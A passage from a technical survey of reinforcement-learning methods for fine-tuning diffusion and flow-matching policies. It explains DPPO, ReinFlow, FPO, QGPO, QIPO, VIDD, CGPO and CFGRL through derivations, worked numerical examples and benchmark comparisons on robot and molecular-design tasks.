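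The split does not apply to the DPPO experiments with image input or furniture assembly, where Ren and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that takes fewer, larger steps. On the image-based Robomimic tasks, they pretrained with 100 steps and then fine-tuned a five-step DDIM chain. They added noise at each DDIM step during training and removed it for evaluation, so the starting noise was then the only source of randomness.

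### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Transport, the hardest Robomimic task in these experiments, requires two robot arms to work together and gives a reward of 1 only on completion. After pretraining on 300 human demonstrations, DPPO exceeded a 90% success rate from state input. DPPO also learned the task from camera images, while a Gaussian policy stayed at 0%. Ren and colleagues believe DPPO was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to exceed 50% on Transport with either kind of input.

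Methods that rely on an action critic performed poorly. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*. Diffusion-QL succeeded 99.8% of the time on the easiest Robomimic task, lifting a block, but only 0.3% of the time on moving a can and 0% on the two harder tasks. Ren and colleagues saw critic-based methods get worse at the start of fine-tuning and suggest that the new critic evaluates the pretrained policy inaccurately. If the only reward is for success, a policy that has stopped succeeding gets no reward to help it recover.

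The furniture experiments are the most interesting, because one of them left the simulator. Ren and colleagues pretrained on 50 simulated demonstrations of each assembly task and rewarded each completed stage. They then ran the policies for One-leg, in which the robot attaches a leg to a tabletop, on a physical robot without any training on real data:

| One-leg policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
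|---|---|---|
| DPPO | not compared here | 16 of 20 trials (80%) |
| Gaussian, fine-tuned with PPO | 88% | 0% |
| Gaussian, PPO plus an imitation loss | 53% | 50% |

The fine-tuned Gaussian policy had learned jittery movements that worked only in the simulator. Adding an imitation loss almost closed the gap between simulation and reality but limited what the policy could learn. DPPO transferred well without such a loss. With twenty trials, the 95% interval for DPPO runs from about 58% to 92%, which is far too narrow to explain a difference of 80 points. The cause is less clear. Ren and colleagues used noise in the actions during training to mimic an imperfect robot controller. DPPO tolerated substantial noise, and this may have helped as much as the denoising itself.

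The fine-tuned policy also recovered from mistakes. The pretrained policy sometimes pushed the peg down without lining it up with the hole and let go, and the peg toppled over. After fine-tuning, the robot adjusted a misaligned peg until it was properly in the hole, then released it.

### Exploring near the demonstrations

To find out why DPPO worked, Ren and colleagues tested it on Avoid, a small task in which a robot arm crosses a table without hitting obstacles. They used three sets of demonstrations, each with two distinct routes, and rewarded the policy only for reaching the far side by the topmost route. A Gaussian policy with added noise, or a mixture of Gaussians, can imitate two routes reasonably well, which makes the comparison with DPPO fair.

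The policies already explored differently in the first round of fine-tuning, before any reward had changed them. DPPO's attempts spread widely but stayed around the demonstrated routes. The Gaussian policy's attempts scattered with less structure, especially on the second set, and the mixture policy explored a smaller area. A Gaussian policy adds noise to the finished action, and no later step corrects it. In a denoising chain, each step adds noise and the next one pulls the result back toward actions like those in the data. The network also processes a noisy chunk of actions as a whole, so the variations tend to be coherent movements.

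The denoising chain also made training more stable. When Ren and colleagues gradually added noise to the executed actions during fine-tuning, the Gaussian and mixture policies collapsed, while DPPO remained stable as long as it used at least four denoising steps. DPPO could also learn with chunks of up to 16 actions, whereas the other two sometimes failed to improve at all with chunks of 16.

Training the last 15 or all 20 denoising steps gave the best results on Avoid, but training only the last 10 was about as good as the Gaussian policy. One likely reason is that this task requires switching routes. If the early steps already lead to the lower route, a trained network that takes over halfway can do little to change it.

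Exploration of this kind is a disadvantage if the solution lies far from the data. Ren and colleagues suspect this is why DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy on an easier version of a lamp assembly task. They expect the most benefit when the demonstrations already cover the ways of succeeding. The demonstrations therefore still shape a DPPO policy, even though its objective has no term for them, because they largely determine which actions the policy samples, and training can only reinforce sampled actions.

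### ReinFlow and FPO: likelihoods for flow policies

DPPO's method fails for an ordinary flow-matching policy, which adds no noise during its steps. Each step is fully determined by the previous one, so its probability density is either zero or infinite, and a ratio of such densities is meaningless. An exact formula exists for flows with infinitely many steps, but it contains an integral that programs can only estimate, and the error grows as the steps get fewer and larger. *ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise to each step. A small second network sets the amount of Gaussian noise based on the robot's observation, the partly formed action and the step number. Every step then has an exact likelihood, even if the policy takes only one.

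Both networks train on the same policy gradient loss, so training also adjusts the amount of exploration, and the noise tends to fade as success approaches 100%. After training, Zhang and colleagues discard the noise network and run the flow alone. On legged locomotion, fine-tuning raised the reward by an average of 135% and took about 83% less time than DPPO. On the Robomimic tasks, ReinFlow reached success rates similar to DPPO's using one generation step for two tasks and four for Transport, while DPPO used five.

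The size of the noise mattered more than anything else they varied. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a simulated four-legged robot stayed at about its pretrained reward, but with enough noise it found ways of moving that earned three times as much. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy was generally unnecessary, and reducing it on a humanoid task let the policy diverge and improve. This agrees with DPPO's lack of a penalty, but these results all come from simulation, and the One-leg results show that a policy with a high simulated score can fail on a real robot.

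*Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, by McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2026), does without path likelihoods altogether. Its algorithm, FPO, estimates PPO's probability ratio from the loss that trains flow models in the first place:

ρ̂ = exp(L_old(a) − L_new(a))

L(a) is the network's average error when it tries to recover the action a from noisy versions of it. If an update lowers that error from 0.50 to 0.45, the estimated ratio is exp(0.05), or about 1.05. This estimate is justified because, with suitable weighting, the negative loss equals a lower bound on the action's log-probability, up to a constant. The estimated ratio then equals the true ratio multiplied by a factor that grows as the bound gets tighter. In practice, a few random noise samples per action are enough. They overestimate the ratio on average, but McAllister and colleagues show that the loss gradient is still unbiased.

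McAllister and colleagues criticize DPPO-style methods for lengthening the sequence of decisions, restricting the choice of sampler, and treating the starting noise as something the policy must observe and respond to. FPO doesn't lengthen the sequence and works with any sampler, including deterministic ones. When they trained policies from scratch on ten control tasks, FPO averaged 759, a Gaussian policy with PPO 668, and DPPO 653. The standard errors are between 45 and 84, so the Gaussian policy and DPPO are effectively tied. FPO also needs careful tuning, since raising the clipping limit from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered its average to 526.

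### NCDPO and DIA: finding the steps that mattered

Yang and colleagues attribute DPPO's slow learning to its longer sequence of decisions. Starting from random weights on two locomotion tasks, DPPO needed more experience than PPO with an ordinary network and ended up with a worse policy. Their alternative, NCDPO, draws all the noise for the chain in advance and treats it as part of the robot's state. Denoising is then deterministic, a⁰ = f(s, noise). NCDPO adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the result, which gives a policy that PPO can train with one decision per action. The gradient passes back through every denoising step, as in Diffusion-QL, but it comes from the likelihood of an action and doesn't require differentiating a critic.

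NCDPO reached 96.7% on Transport, compared with 91.3% for DPPO, and the two were nearly tied on Robomimic's other tasks. NCDPO's lead was much larger in locomotion. On one running task, it scored 122 and DPPO scored 82, on a scale where 100 is the score of an ordinary network trained from scratch with PPO. Network size may explain some of the difference, because the listed settings give NCDPO's policy seven layers of 1,024 units and DPPO's three layers of 512.

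Yang and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning diffusion policies directly with policy gradients kept raising the network's imitation loss, even on the policy's own actions. A diffusion model learns to reverse a specific noising process, but a policy gradient reinforces any sequence of denoising steps that ends in a good action, so the fine-tuned steps can stop matching the reverse of that process. The policy may still act well, but its noise predictions no longer reliably give the score of the actions it produces. Regularly training the network to imitate its own recent behavior greatly reduced the problem.

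*DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPPO's nested decisions but assigns credit to them differently. DPPO gives every denoising step behind an action the same advantage, scaled only by the step's position in the chain. DIA learns a value for partly denoised actions, as BDPO does, and credits each step with the change in value it causes. Suppose the expected reward starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 when one step commits the action to a good route, and falls to 0.8 when the next and final step makes the movement slightly clumsy. DPPO gives both steps +0.3 before scaling, while DIA gives the first +0.4 and the second −0.1.

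Sohal and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this gives the same expected gradient as the ordinary advantage, so the benefit has to come from less noise in practice. They add the new signal to the ordinary advantage instead of replacing it, because learned values are not exact. They also tried a single advantage calculation along the whole flattened sequence of decisions, but on Transport its training reward was 235, compared with 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA.

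On Transport, DIA succeeded about as often as DPPO (91% and 90%) but cut the median time to completion by 21%. On a harder lamp assembly task, it raised success from 35% to 47%. The largest difference appeared in a simulated kitchen with four subtasks, on a dataset where no demonstration contains all four. DPPO averaged 3.00 subtasks and never completed the full set, while DIA completed it in 69% of attempts. The demonstrations still supplied the individual skills, but the sequence that earned the full reward was new. Better credit assignment can therefore help policy gradients find solutions outside the demonstrations, even though Ren and colleagues observed that fine-tuned policies tend to stay close to them. Sohal and colleagues have not yet tested DIA on a physical robot.

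### When pretraining helps

A diffusion policy is not the best choice for every task. Gao and colleagues compared DPPO, FPO++ (a successor to FPO) and GenPO (which computes exact likelihoods with an invertible model) with plain PPO in IsaacLab, a robot simulator, on four ordinary locomotion tasks, such as making a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. Each run followed the standard PPO procedure, starting from an untrained policy, and used 4,096 parallel simulations and 200 million frames in total. Plain PPO with a Gaussian policy gave the best and most stable results overall.

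GenPO and FPO++ performed reasonably well, but GenPO took far more computing resources to train, and FPO++ sometimes collapsed. Gao and colleagues traced the collapses to actions with a negative advantage. FPO++ makes such an action less likely by increasing the network's error on it, and that error has no upper limit.

Ren and colleagues' own tests of training from scratch support this. In locomotion, DPPO reached reasonable scores but learned more slowly than a Gaussian policy and took about six times as long to run. These tasks give reward continually, so an untrained policy's random movements are enough to show how to improve. Being able to represent several distinct ways of walking helps little if one good way is enough.

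Some from-scratch results do favor flow policies. FPO scored higher than the Gaussian policy on eight of McAllister and colleagues' ten control tasks. In another experiment, a simulated humanoid had to follow recorded human motion. With targets for every joint, the Gaussian policy succeeded slightly more often than FPO, 98.7% to 96.4%. With a target only for the root of the body, which left many acceptable motions for the other joints, FPO succeeded 54.3% of the time and the Gaussian policy 29.8%.

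In Transport, by contrast, random movements almost never complete the task, so fine-tuning has no success to reinforce unless the policy already succeeds sometimes. The Gaussian policy that stayed at 0% when working from camera images had learned from the same demonstrations as DPPO, but not well enough to finish the task even occasionally.

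## QGPO and QIPO: replacing guidance at sampling with weighted training

Diffusion-QL and DPPO differ from guided sampling in so many ways that comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of moving the objective into the weights. Two offline methods, QGPO and QIPO, come closer to a controlled comparison. Both target the tilted distribution, which is the reference policy with each action reweighted by exp(Q/λ). QGPO (Lu et al., 2023) uses one network to imitate the dataset and another to guide denoising. QIPO, introduced in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2025), keeps QGPO's network structure but drops the guide. Instead, it gives actions with higher Q-values more weight during training.

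### The correct guide for a noisy action

The critic's gradient is the right guide for a finished action, but the denoising chain needs one for noisy actions. To find it, take a clean action a⁰ from the tilted distribution and add noise up to step i. The probability of landing on a particular noisy action aⁱ is

π⋆ᵢ(aⁱ|s) = ∫ q(aⁱ|a⁰) · ν(a⁰|s) · exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) / Z(s) da⁰

where q is the forward noising process. By Bayes' rule, q(aⁱ|a⁰) · ν(a⁰|s) equals νᵢ(aⁱ|s) · p(a⁰|aⁱ,s). Here νᵢ is the distribution of noisy actions under the reference policy, and p is the probability that aⁱ came from a⁰. Since νᵢ doesn't depend on a⁰, it comes out of the integral:

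π⋆ᵢ(aⁱ|s) = νᵢ(aⁱ|s) · E[exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) | aⁱ] / Z(s)

The noisy distribution is therefore tilted too, but by an intermediate value instead of the critic's own:

Qᵢ(s,aⁱ) = λ · log E[exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) | aⁱ]

The exact guidance is ∇Qᵢ(s,aⁱ)/λ, and Lu and colleagues show that earlier guides did not compute it. In the earlier obstacle example, suppose a half-denoised action is equally likely to end on a left route worth 0 or a right route worth 2, while the midpoint is worth −5. One common shortcut averages the possible clean actions and scores the result, which gives −5. Diffuser's reward model J is trained with squared error, so it predicts the average reward, which is 1. With λ = 0.5, the correct Qᵢ is 0.5 · log((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 1.66. This is between the average reward and the best one, and it approaches the best as λ shrinks.

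Only the gradient of this value affects sampling, and the gradients differ more than the values do. Let p be the probability that the chain ends on the right route. The average reward is 2p, so after division by λ its gradient with respect to p is always 4. The exact guide's gradient is about 35 when p is 0.01, 1.9 when p is 0.5 and 1.0 when p is 0.99, so it steers strongly toward the right route while that route is unlikely and more weakly once the chain is heading there.

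### Training the guide by comparison

The intermediate value is an average over all the clean actions that a noisy action might become, and it cannot practically be computed exactly during sampling. Lu and colleagues train a network f to estimate it by comparing actions. For each state, they take K actions and add noise to each, up to the same step. Each clean action gets a share proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the critic's score, and the shares add up to one. With two actions scored 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the shares are 0.12 and 0.88. The network f scores the noisy versions, and training adjusts it so that the shares computed from exp(f) match the critic's as closely as possible.

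The same noisy action can come from many clean ones, so f has to learn an average of the labels. With enough data and a large enough network, the gradient of f equals the exact guidance. Near pure noise, a noisy action carries almost no information about the clean action it came from, so the best f is nearly flat and correctly applies almost no guidance. Comparing actions is sufficient because adding a constant to f doesn't change its gradient. Using shares instead of raw exponentials introduces a small bias, which disappears as K grows, but makes training much more stable.

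This procedure needs several actions for each state, but an offline dataset usually has only one. Lu and colleagues therefore generate K actions per state in advance with the imitation model. They reuse these actions to train the critic, which avoids running the guided sampler at every training step. QGPO trains an imitation model, a critic and a guide, but uses only the imitation model and the guide to choose an action. The guide is already a kind of distillation, since it extends the critic's value estimates to noisy actions.

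### Weighting the examples instead

QIPO changes the usual noise-prediction loss by multiplying each example by a weight:

L(θ) = E[w(s,a⁰) · ‖ε̂(aⁱ,s,i) − ε‖²], with w(s,a⁰) = exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) / Z(s)

The expectation is over actions from the reference policy, noise levels and noise. The weight is exactly the ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference policy, π⋆(a⁰|s)/ν(a⁰|s). For any quantity g that depends on the action,

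E_ν[w · g] = Σ ν · (π⋆/ν) · g = Σ π⋆ · g = E_π⋆[g]

The weighted loss on the existing data therefore equals the ordinary loss on data from π⋆. No such dataset exists, but minimizing the weighted loss produces the same network that ordinary training on one would, and that network generates actions from π⋆. In the earlier two-action example, ten recorded actions would include eight of A and two of B. At λ = 0.5, each B counts 7.39 times as much as each A, so the network in effect trains on 8 parts A and 14.8 parts B, or 65% B.

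One can also fix a noisy action and ask which prediction minimizes the weighted loss. The answer is a weighted average of the noise that could have produced it:

ε̂⋆(aⁱ,s,i) = E[exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) · ε | aⁱ] / E[exp(Q(s,a⁰)/λ) | aⁱ]

After the usual rescaling from noise to score, this is ∇ log νᵢ + ∇Qᵢ/λ. In the ideal case, QIPO's single network therefore outputs the same sum that QGPO computes from two networks, its imitation model and its guide. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as turning policy improvement into weighted regression. The regression weights require only the critic's scores, so training never differentiates the critic or learns an intermediate value.

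In practice, Zhang and colleagues first train the network to imitate the recorded actions and then train the critic. For each state, they combine the recorded action with actions sampled from the network, and they weight each action by exp(Q/λ) divided by its sum over the set. From time to time, they replace the sampled actions with new ones from the partly trained policy.

### Scores with and without the guide

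Averaging the nine D4RL locomotion scores that Gao and colleagues collected gives 86.6 for QGPO and 86.0 for QIPO. The QIPO scores are those of its flow-matching version. Zhang and colleagues report slightly higher averages, partly because their own table has 78.6 for one walking dataset where the later collection has 75.6. Their results include a diffusion version, which is the closer match to QGPO:

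| | QGPO | QIPO, diffusion | QIPO, flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective at run time | separate guide | in the weights | in the weights |
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 86.6 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Mazes (6 datasets) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| Time per action | 75 ms | 56 ms | 27 ms |

On locomotion tasks, QIPO, which puts the objective in the weights, performed about as well as QGPO, which leaves it in a guide. QIPO also sampled faster, because QGPO has to compute the guide's gradient at every denoising step. The diffusion version of QIPO took 26% less time per action. The flow version reduced the time further, partly because it uses a different generative model.

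However, scores on individual datasets differ considerably more than the averages do. On one hopping dataset, QGPO scored 98.0 and the diffusion version of QIPO scored 89.5, while on a walking dataset QIPO scored higher, with 90.1 to QGPO's 84.4. In one of the two hardest mazes, QGPO scored 64.8 and QIPO 40.5, with a standard deviation of 20 across QIPO's runs. QGPO's scores are averages over five runs and QIPO's over eight, and each method's scores come from its own paper, with its own tuning.

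The two methods also tilt the distribution by different amounts. QGPO can multiply its guide by a factor larger than 1, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it then no longer samples exactly from the tilted distribution. QIPO's periodic resampling makes its tilt stronger than λ alone would make it. A tie between the two tuned methods is therefore good evidence that either can reach this level of performance, but weaker evidence that the trained policies behave alike.

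Other results suggest that the training method matters more than whether the objective is in the weights or in an external guide. DAC, the algorithm from *Diffusion Actor-Critic*, averages about 93.9 in Gao and colleagues' re-run, and the method in *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches 92.8. Both put the objective in the weights, as QIPO does, but their leads over QIPO are much larger than the gap between QIPO and QGPO.

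Lu and colleagues also measured how much Diffusion-QL depends on its critic after training. They re-ran it and scored the final policies twice, first with the critic choosing among 50 sampled actions and then with a single sampled action. The locomotion average fell from 86.3 to 75.6, and the score on one hopping dataset fell from 100.7 to 63.1. About 11 points of the average came from selection at run time, not from the trained weights. QGPO scored 86.6 with single samples, though a guide steered the sampling of each one.

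In the mazes, the re-run of Diffusion-QL averaged only about 26 with or without selection, compared with the 69.6 that Wang and colleagues reported. Their choice of snapshots may explain much of the gap.

### Distillation: learning from guided samples

A model can also learn from examples that a guided or reweighted version of itself produces. This is called distillation, with the guided version as the teacher and the model in training as the student. AdaptDiffuser (2023) applied the idea to trajectory models like Diffuser. It generates trajectories with reward guidance, keeps those that pass a quality check, and fine-tunes the model on them. The check is important because these models generate states as well as actions, so guidance can produce physically impossible movements, and training on them would teach the model false physics. A policy that outputs only actions avoids this problem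 because the environment determines what happens next.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, apply distillation to proteins, DNA and small molecules. Their rewards often come from programs that provide no gradient, such as a simulator that estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. In their method, VIDD, the teacher is the model itself with each denoising step reweighted:

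p⋆(xⁱ⁻¹|xⁱ) = p(xⁱ⁻¹|xⁱ) · exp((vᵢ₋₁(xⁱ⁻¹) − vᵢ(xⁱ))/λ)

Here x is the molecule, and v is the same intermediate value as in QGPO, with the reward in place of Q. Running all the teacher's steps in sequence would sample from the tilted distribution. Each round of VIDD then has three stages:

1. Generate partly denoised molecules, some with the original model and some with a recent copy of the student.
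2. From each one, take a denoising step with the recent copy, and compute the step's weight from the change in v. With λ = 1, a step that raises the value by 1 gets a weight of 2.72, and a step that lowers it by 1 gets 0.37.
3. Train the student to make the heavily weighted steps more likely.

Every 5 to 50 rounds, depending on the task, the current student replaces the copy, which gives a better teacher. VIDD has the network predict the finished molecule in one step and uses the reward of that prediction in place of a learned v. This shortcut gave −5 in the obstacle example, so the teacher only approximates the tilted distribution.

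Su and colleagues compared VIDD with DDPO, the policy gradient method for diffusion models, and with a simpler form of weighted training. The simpler method takes samples from the original model and weights the usual loss by their rewards. The table gives the median scores (higher is better), with the best of 32 or 128 samples from the original model for comparison:

| Task | Original model | Best-of-N | Weighted training | DDPO | VIDD |
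|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein with the requested folded sheets | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Predicted activity of a DNA sequence | 0.14 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 7.38 | 8.28 |
| Predicted binding to the protein PD-L1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Predicted binding to the protein IFNAR2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Small molecule's fit to a target protein | 7.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

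VIDD beat the other training methods on every task, but on some tasks it moved only part of the benefit of run-time search into the weights. For small molecules, choosing the best of 32 samples from the original model beat taking one sample from the trained model. Doing both raised the score to 12.1. For IFNAR2, choosing among 128 samples from the trained model raised the score from 0.51 to 0.66.

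High predicted scores can come from exploiting a flawed reward, so Su and colleagues checked the DNA sequences with a separate model that predicts whether they are accessible in the cell. About 82% of VIDD's sequences passed, compared with 9% of DDPO's. This suggests that VIDD's improvement was at least partly real, though the check is also a prediction rather than a laboratory test. Su and colleagues warn that their rewards are proxies for biological usefulness and that overly aggressive settings can amplify the rewards' errors.

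They also argue that VIDD should avoid collapsing onto a few solutions because it minimizes KL(teacher‖student), while policy gradients correspond to the reverse order. But a student that copies its teacher faithfully still loses diversity if each new teacher is less diverse, and the diversity scores don't show that VIDD avoids collapse. On the folded-sheet task, diversity fell from 0.91 to 0.52 with both VIDD and DDPO. For PD-L1, it fell from 0.90 to 0.55 with VIDD and 0.53 with DDPO. DDPO kept more diversity for IFNAR2 but barely improved the binding score there.

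### What repeated rounds do

QIPO's resampling compounds the tilt, as DPPO's updates do, because each round reweights samples from an already tilted policy. With a fixed critic, the ideal result after n rounds is

πₙ(a|s) ∝ ν(a|s) · exp(n · Q(s,a)/λ)

This is the tilted distribution for λ/n. Suppose the reference policy, like the demonstrators, takes an action 0.1% of the time, and the critic's value for that action is 2 higher than for every other action. At λ = 0.5, the first round raises the action's probability to about 5%, the second to 75% and the third to 99.4%. If the critic's value is wrong, the three rounds amplify the error by the same amount.

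Zhang and colleagues correctly emphasize that the policy keeps the form of a tilted reference policy throughout, but the restraint weakens with each round, and the policy can end up very far from typical behavior. In the formula, an action with zero probability under ν stays at zero, but a neural network doesn't guarantee this. It generates new actions near those it has learned, and the next round can select the best of these, so the policy can gradually move into regions that the original data never covered. VIDD continues to generate some training inputs with the original model, which keeps them varied, but each new teacher starts from the latest student.

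Repeated rounds help because a strong tilt is hard to learn in one step. Most of the original policy's samples have low value, so a single round with a small λ would give nearly all the weight to a few examples. Resampling concentrates later examples where values are high, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes the learned policy more robust. In Su and colleagues' comparison, weighted training on samples from only the original model improved binding to PD-L1 from 0.15 to just 0.16, while VIDD reached 0.82. VIDD also weights individual denoising steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but the original model clearly produced too few good examples to learn from.

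Drawing the examples from the original reference policy every time, or adding a penalty for distance from it, keeps the original restraint but gives up some of the improvement from repetition.

### When good actions are hard to sample

Weighted training can reinforce a good action only if it appears among the examples, which becomes less likely as actions gain dimensions. If each joint of a body independently has a one-in-two chance of moving well, one sample in 64 gets every joint right with 6 joints, but only about one in two million does with 21. A critic's gradient, by contrast, gives a direction for adjusting all 21 joints at once.

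Gao and colleagues found this pattern in online learning. They tested three methods on tasks with 1, 4, 6, 12 and 21 action dimensions and compared each with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a Gaussian policy. As the dimension grew, the two methods that use the critic's gradient remained competitive, while SDAC, which weights samples, fell well behind. The tasks also differ in other ways, since making a humanoid walk is harder than balancing a pole, but the result fits the explanation. They conclude that weighted methods need carefully designed ways to propose actions. Weighted methods also train slowly, because they sample many actions for each update. SDAC ran 256 training steps per second, compared with 603 for the gradient-based DACER.

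QGPO and QIPO tied on tasks with few action dimensions, at most six in locomotion and eight in the mazes, so the comparison can't establish whether weighted training would keep up with a gradient-based guide on a humanoid. *Reverse Flow Matching* (2026) shows that targets built from value-weighted noise and targets built from the critic's gradients are two estimates of the same quantity, so combining them can give a less noisy estimate than either one without changing the target policy.

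*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of methods that learn from sampled candidates. As training narrows the policy, its candidates and their critic scores become more alike, so choosing the best one brings little improvement. The paper's online method, CGPO, uses guidance to construct a better action and then trains the policy to reproduce it.

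For each state, CGPO runs one denoising chain and applies the critic's gradient only in the last few steps, when the network's prediction of the finished action is more reliable. At each guided step, it mixes the random noise with the direction of the critic's gradient and rescales the result to σ√d, the typical length of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in d dimensions. Guidance can then change the step's direction without making the step unusually large.

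The finished action becomes the target for ordinary noise-prediction training, with a weight of

w(s) = max(Q(s,a_guided) − V(s), 0)

V(s) is a learned estimate of the critic's score for the policy's unguided actions in that state. If guidance raised the score from 10 to 12, the example gets a weight of 2. If guidance didn't raise the score, the example has no effect. A second loss term trains on random actions to preserve some variety. The policy learns from guided actions but always acts without guidance, both when collecting experience and after training. Each update starts from the current policy, so the improvements compound. Unlike QIPO's fixed dataset, new experience can correct the critic's mistakes.

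CGPO had the best score on all five simulated locomotion tasks after a million steps of experience. On Ant, a four-legged body, it reached 7,272, and the next-best method reached 6,425. On a humanoid, it reached 7,131, while no other method exceeded 5,354. In an ablation on Ant, removing guidance lowered performance substantially, and guidance without the step-size limit recovered only part of the loss. Each score is the method's best at any point during training. The baselines also vary between implementations. SDAC scored only 1,405 on Ant here, whereas Gao and colleagues found it among the two strongest methods across six locomotion tasks.

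Ding and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to insert a cylindrical peg into a hole, with people stepping in when it repeatedly went wrong. After 15,000 training steps, the CGPO policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 13 of 20 for SAC. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment shows that a diffusion policy trained on critic-guided actions can control a real robot without a guide at run time.

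## CFGRL, π*0.6 and DSRL: trained policies with an adjustable objective

Several newer methods fall between QGPO's separate guide and QIPO's fully trained-in objective. They train on rewards or value estimates and usually need no critic after training, but they still give an operator some control over the trained policy. CFGRL and π*0.6 provide this control through an extra input to the network, while DSRL uses a small second network to choose the noise from which denoising starts.

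### One network, with and without a label

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance for image generation in 2022. They trained a single network on labeled images and randomly removed some of the labels, so it also learned to generate images without labels. At sampling time, the program computes predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference between them, which makes the image fit its label better.

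*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies classifier-free guidance to policies. Its method, CFGRL, uses an ordinary offline critic to compute the advantage A(s,a) of each recorded action. It labels the action o = 1 if the advantage is zero or more and o = 0 if it is negative. It then trains a flow-matching network to produce the recorded actions from the state and the label, with the label blanked out in 10% of the examples. The loss is the usual imitation loss, which weights good and bad actions equally. After training, the network imitates all the data when the label is blank and only the good actions when o = 1.

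To act, the program runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with a blank label and once with o = 1, and combines the results:

∇ log ν(a|s) + w · (∇ log ν(a|s, o=1) − ∇ log ν(a|s))

Here ν is the reference policy and w is the guidance weight. Setting w to 0 gives the imitator, setting it to 1 gives the policy that imitates good actions, and larger values extrapolate beyond both.

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals ∇ log p(o=1|s,a), the direction that makes the action more likely to count as good. It replaces the critic's gradient in ordinary guidance, so there is no need to differentiate a critic. It is also correct for noisy actions, because the network trains on noisy actions with their labels, whereas QGPO needed a separately trained guide to handle them correctly.

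Frans and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting can't make a policy worse. Take any policy of the form

π(a|s) ∝ ν(a|s) · f(A(s,a))

where f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Within one state, the average value of the new policy's actions is

E_π[Q] = E_ν[f · Q] / E_ν[f] ≥ E_ν[Q] = V(s)

The inequality holds because f and Q rise together, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. If the new policy chooses at least as well as the old one in every state, it also collects at least as much reward overall, by a standard theorem. The tilted distribution is the case f(A) = exp(A/λ). Raising f to the power w still meets the conditions, so every w ≥ 0 gives a policy at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and it doesn't show how large the improvement will be.

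### Why the weight works differently from the theory

With a yes/no label, f is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the ideal policy is the same for every w above zero. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but found that changing w still improved performance.

Suppose the reference policy takes a poor action 60% of the time (advantage −1), a decent one 30% of the time (+1) and an excellent one 10% of the time (+3). Conditioning on o = 1 removes the poor action and leaves the decent one at 75% and the excellent one at 25%, which raises the average advantage from 0 to 1.5. In theory, no value of w can change the ratio of decent to excellent actions, because both have the same label. The tilted distribution with λ = 0.5 would give the excellent action a probability of about 95%.

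In practice, w has an effect because the chain works on noisy actions, whose labels are uncertain. If the recorded actions are numbers spread around 0 and every positive one counts as good, a half-denoised action at 0.5 will probably, but not certainly, end up positive. The guidance therefore still points toward larger numbers, and a larger w pushes harder. This helps if larger actions are better. But if the best action is 0.2 and everything above it is barely worthwhile, the labels and the push are the same. So w controls how far actions move from those labeled bad, which is only a rough substitute for how good they are.

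Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, analyze a more general source of error. At any single noise level, mixing two scores gives exactly the score of a weighted product of the two noisy distributions. But multiplying two noisy distributions gives a different result from multiplying the clean ones and then adding noise, so the sampling chain generally doesn't end at the intended product. The error is proportional to w(1 − w) and to the squared difference between the two scores. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 at w = 0.5 and −6 at w = 3. It is zero at w = 0, where CFGRL imitates all actions, and at w = 1, where it imitates only the good ones, but its magnitude grows as CFGRL extrapolates beyond w = 1.

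A graded label would at least make the ideal policy depend on w. Frans and colleagues note that one could replace the yes/no rule for this purpose, but they kept it for simplicity.

### CFGRL with a critic and with goals

Frans and colleagues compared ways of turning the same critic into a policy. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. Weighted regression trains a diffusion policy with more weight on high-advantage examples, much as QIPO does. The ending "ph" marks demonstrations from one skilled operator, and "mh" marks those from several operators of mixed ability.

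| Task | Weighted regression | FQL | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic square-ph | 15.6 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
| Robomimic can-mh | 64.4 | 41.1 | 77.8 |
| Robomimic lift-mh | 80.0 | 80.0 | 97.8 |
| Robomimic transport-ph | 5.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Large point maze | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 5.0 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| Moving one cube | 40.0 | 56.7 | 45.8 |

CFGRL scored highest on all eight Robomimic datasets, tying on one, but results on the other tasks were mixed. One likely reason for the large gain on square-ph is that weighted regression gets most of its training signal from a few heavily weighted examples, while CFGRL learns from all of them. On Transport, all three methods scored far below the 90% that DPPO reached by training in the simulator.

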